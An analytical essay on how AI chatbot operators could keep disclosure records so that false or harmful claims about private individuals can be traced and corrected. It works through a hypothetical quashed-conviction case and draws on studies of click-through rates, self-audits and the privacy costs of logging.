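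1. Fennimarsh complains to the operator and encloses the appeal judgment. The operator finds the record and withholds the claim while it checks. This fails if she never learns of the answer, if the operator has already deleted the record, or if nobody acts, as Robert Starbuck alleges happened after he wrote to Google.
2. The newspaper adds the appeal to its article. It may refuse, because the article was accurate in 2009, or it may have closed. It may also delete the article, and then the model can fall back on its memory.
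3. The operator, or the search company it relies on, fetches the new version. An old copy can survive in a cache or a summary, and a crawler may not return to a small newspaper's archive for a long time.
4. The operator repeats the shop owner's question in several wordings and checks the answers. It can stop too early, because a few good answers prove very little.

Chance is a serious problem in the repeat test. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) cites a study that found a 33 percent inconsistency rate in whether Google showed an AI Overview for a given query. The operator could easily mistake a missing overview for a successful correction. Even when the system always answers, if an old claim still appears in 5 percent of answers, ten tests in a row will miss it about 60 percent of the time. The operator needs 59 answers in a row without the claim to be 95 percent confident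 that the rate is below 5 percent.

If each of the four steps had an independent 80 percent chance of working, the whole correction would succeed only 41 percent of the time. Keeping a record shows which step failed, so Fennimarsh knows whether to write to the newspaper again or to the operator, but it doesn't by itself make the correction more likely to succeed.

She may still be dissatisfied after the answer is corrected. The chatbot would now answer that one court convicted her and another quashed the conviction, which is accurate and well sourced but could still lose her the job. She wants the operator to withhold the conviction entirely. Because the record keeps the disclosure rule separate from the sources, she can argue, without disputing any facts, that the rule should exclude quashed convictions of private individuals.

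### The same conviction from memory

If the chatbot had answered without searching, the record would contain the question, the model version, the rule and the choice, but no page or passage. The person field would be nearly empty, because the model would have had no page details to match to Fennimarsh. She could still complain, but she would have no publisher to write to. If the newspaper corrected its article, the model's weights would stay the same.

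The operator could block the output, which might also hide the news of her appeal, or try to remove the claim by unlearning or retraining. She wouldn't learn from any of these remedies where the claim came from.

She couldn't find out by questioning the model either. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) points out that a memorised fact and a guess can look exactly the same in the output. The model may have learned the claim from the 2009 article, confused Fennimarsh with someone of the same name, or guessed because it associates bookkeepers with fraud. Training it without the article would help only if the claim came from there.

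If the operator bars accusations that have no source passage, an auditor can still use the blank fields to count the accusations that broke the rule.

### Do readers open the links?

A visible source also lets readers catch errors if they open it. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports on the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18 percent of their almost 69,000 different Google searches produced an AI summary. Users clicked a link in the summary on 1 percent of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent when there was no summary.

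Pew counted only the first three links in each summary and collected the summaries in April, so some may have differed from what users saw. The true click rate may therefore be somewhat higher. The Decoder reports a usability study in which people clicked links inside AI Overviews 7.4 percent of the time on desktop and 19 percent on phones, although people may be more careful in such a study than at home.

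Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed Pew's data. The drop in clicks on search results remained after they controlled for query type and individual habits, but they couldn't show that the summaries caused it.

In an experiment from early 2026, Agarwal and Sen (*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*) recruited 1,065 Americans and used a browser extension to hide AI Overviews from a random group. Among searches that would have produced an overview, 72 percent ended without a click to an outside website in the ordinary group, compared with 54 percent in the group with overviews hidden. Both groups were about equally satisfied with their searches. The experiment counted clicks from anywhere on the page, so it doesn't show how many people opened the overview's own sources.

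People describe themselves as more diligent. In a survey for the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), chatbot users were more likely than users of search or social media to say they clicked through to verify a story. GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, reports that 42 percent of chatbot users in the survey said they always or often click through to the original source. The Reuters Institute warns that such answers may not match behaviour. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British study for a publishers' association in which only 26 percent of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link. About a third of users felt no need to click if they completely trusted the source. A respected newspaper's name beside Fennimarsh's conviction could therefore discourage some readers from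 opening the article.

Unread citations can also do harm. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate how much they trusted the answers. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, and for some participants the citations were random links taken from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10 percent. They put less trust in the answers whose citations they checked, perhaps because doubt had led them to check.

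A link under a false accusation may therefore make the accusation more believable to the nine in ten readers who don't check the link. This is a drawback of requiring sources, and a strong reason for the operator itself to check that the source supports the answer before showing it.

None of these studies gives separate figures for questions about people. Readers may be more curious about an accusation than about a recipe, but they have less at stake than the person accused. Participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) often skipped verification when the information didn't matter to them personally. If one reader in a hundred opens the source and one in five of those reports the error, 500 people see the accusation for every report. The operator can't leave error-checking to its users, so the record has to be useful to Fennimarsh and to auditors.

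### When people audit their own names

In a survey of 155 European Union residents, Staufer and Morehouse found that 60 percent wanted to use a tool to check what models associate with them, and another 20 percent might. Participants were most worried that a model would produce their phone number, home address or medical condition.

The 303 other people who used the tool mostly tested harmless facts such as hair colour. Fewer than 3 percent tested their phone number, fewer than 3 percent tested a medical condition, and only three people tested convictions. One likely reason is that users had to enter the true answer, part of which went to the AI company along with their name. Fennimarsh would have to describe her conviction to find out whether the model associated it with her. People who audit themselves will probably miss many of the claims that could hurt them most.

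Many also don't know what to do with a bad result. Nearly 70 percent of the tool's users had at least one question about filing a request for erasure. They most often asked how to submit one (55 percent), how long it would take (41 percent) and what it would cost (38 percent). Thirty-five percent asked what information or evidence they would need.

On that last question, a data protection lawyer whom Staufer and Morehouse consulted suggested improving the tool by having it provide the date, the model version, the exact prompts, the number of queries and a measure of how consistently the claim appears. The lawyer also suggested that it encourage users to save the output at a stable link and try the prompts in the ordinary chatbot. Most of this belongs in the question field of a disclosure record. Neither study followed a request through to see whether anyone obtained a correction.

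Retrieval makes it harder for people outside the operator to keep evidence of an answer. Staufer and colleagues explain that the same prompt can produce a different answer once the search results change, so the evidence only shows what the system answered at one moment. The operator can solve this by storing copies of the pages, but Fennimarsh has only her screenshot. She should be able to download the operator's record of an answer about her, with the asker's name removed.

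### Objections to keeping records

The most serious objection is that the records are themselves personal data about two people. The shop owner's question shows whom he suspects, and the stored copy of the article still reports Fennimarsh's conviction after the newspaper has corrected the original. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring model training does.

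An operator can reduce the risk by storing the asker's identity separately and keeping full records only for sensitive claims. The logging checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes sensible questions about who may read, query or export the logs and whether an attempt to tamper with them triggers an alert. Operators should also set a deletion date. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) pairs the duty to keep records with the GDPR rule that a company should keep only what it needs. A complaint may arrive after the deletion date, so one compromise is to delete the stored page but keep its address, date and a digital fingerprint. The fingerprint can confirm that someone else's copy has the same text, but it can't recreate the page.

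The operator should also avoid indexing the records by the names of the people described, because that would create a file on each person. It could index them by page address instead. When the Harrowmere newspaper corrects its article, the operator can then find every answer that used the article's address without searching anyone's conversations for "Fennimarsh". It can't do this for answers from memory, because they have no page address to look up.

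Another objection is that a model's stated reason may not be the real one. If a model writes that it disclosed the conviction because the shop owner had a legitimate interest, that sentence is generated text like the rest of the answer. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) describes records that link each claim to its evidence, the model version and the human reviewer. These records show what material a model was given but not whether it relied on that material, so the paper is too optimistic in arguing that they allow an auditor to reconstruct the reasoning behind a decision when a model made it. The records should therefore list events, such as which page the system fetched and which filter ran, and mark any explanation by the model as unverified. To find out what caused a decision, the auditor has to change the stored pages and run the question again.

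Links also stop working. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) lists ways retrieval can fail, including citing evidence that nobody can later reconstruct. Storing a copy of the source solves this problem for the auditor but reduces privacy, as already described.

Copies on other sites are harder to deal with. If three websites republished the 2009 article, the newspaper's correction doesn't change their copies, and the chatbot may cite one of those next. The operator can compare newly retrieved pages with the stored old version and flag close matches, but this will miss paraphrases. The operator also has no control over what other companies' chatbots retrieve, so Fennimarsh would have to complain to each company.

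The operator writes the records that an auditor would use to check it. Ojewale and colleagues want tamper-evident logs, in which later changes leave a trace, but these logs can't reveal an entry that the operator never made. Ansari rates many of the tools for monitoring deployed models as ready for use, but only if the operator cooperates. An outside auditor can test for missing entries by asking the chatbot questions anonymously and then demanding the records of those answers.

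### Who would read the records?

Complete records help only if someone reviews them. Ojewale and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a bank's mortgage chatbot and a hospital's note-writing assistant. A loan officer passes on a customer's complaint at the bank, and the patient safety office notices a cluster of incidents at the hospital. Both organisations already employ people to investigate such problems, but nobody has that job when a shop owner reads an answer about Fennimarsh, a bookkeeper, and hires someone else. Under American credit law, a consumer's dispute starts a 30-day deadline for an investigation, but Fennimarsh can't dispute an answer she has never seen. Somebody would have to review a random sample of accusations without waiting for complaints.

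A trial could measure both how much the records speed up corrections and whether reviewers find errors unprompted. Researchers would publish web pages about invented people, each with one planted error, and file complaints with an operator that had agreed to take part. They would divide the errors at random into three groups:

- The system retrieves the pages, and the operator's staff see the full record.
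- The system retrieves the pages, but the staff see only the complaint and the answer.
- A small model learns the pages in training and answers from memory.

The researchers would correct each page a fixed time after the staff asked, so that slow publishers didn't obscure the comparison. They would measure the time from the complaint until the system gave 59 answers in a row without the error, then test again after 30 and 90 days in case it had returned. They would have to count errors that nobody fixed as unresolved, because averaging only the successful corrections would make a company that ignored the hard ones look better than it was. To distinguish a system that corrects 50 percent of errors within a month from one that corrects 70 percent, the trial would need about 93 errors in each group.

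The researchers would plant another set of errors without filing complaints about them. Reviewers would read a random sample of records, and the researchers would count how many of the planted errors in the sample the reviewers noticed. Measuring delays at real publishers would require a separate study that followed people with genuine complaints, since a newspaper's delay could easily be longer than all the other steps combined.
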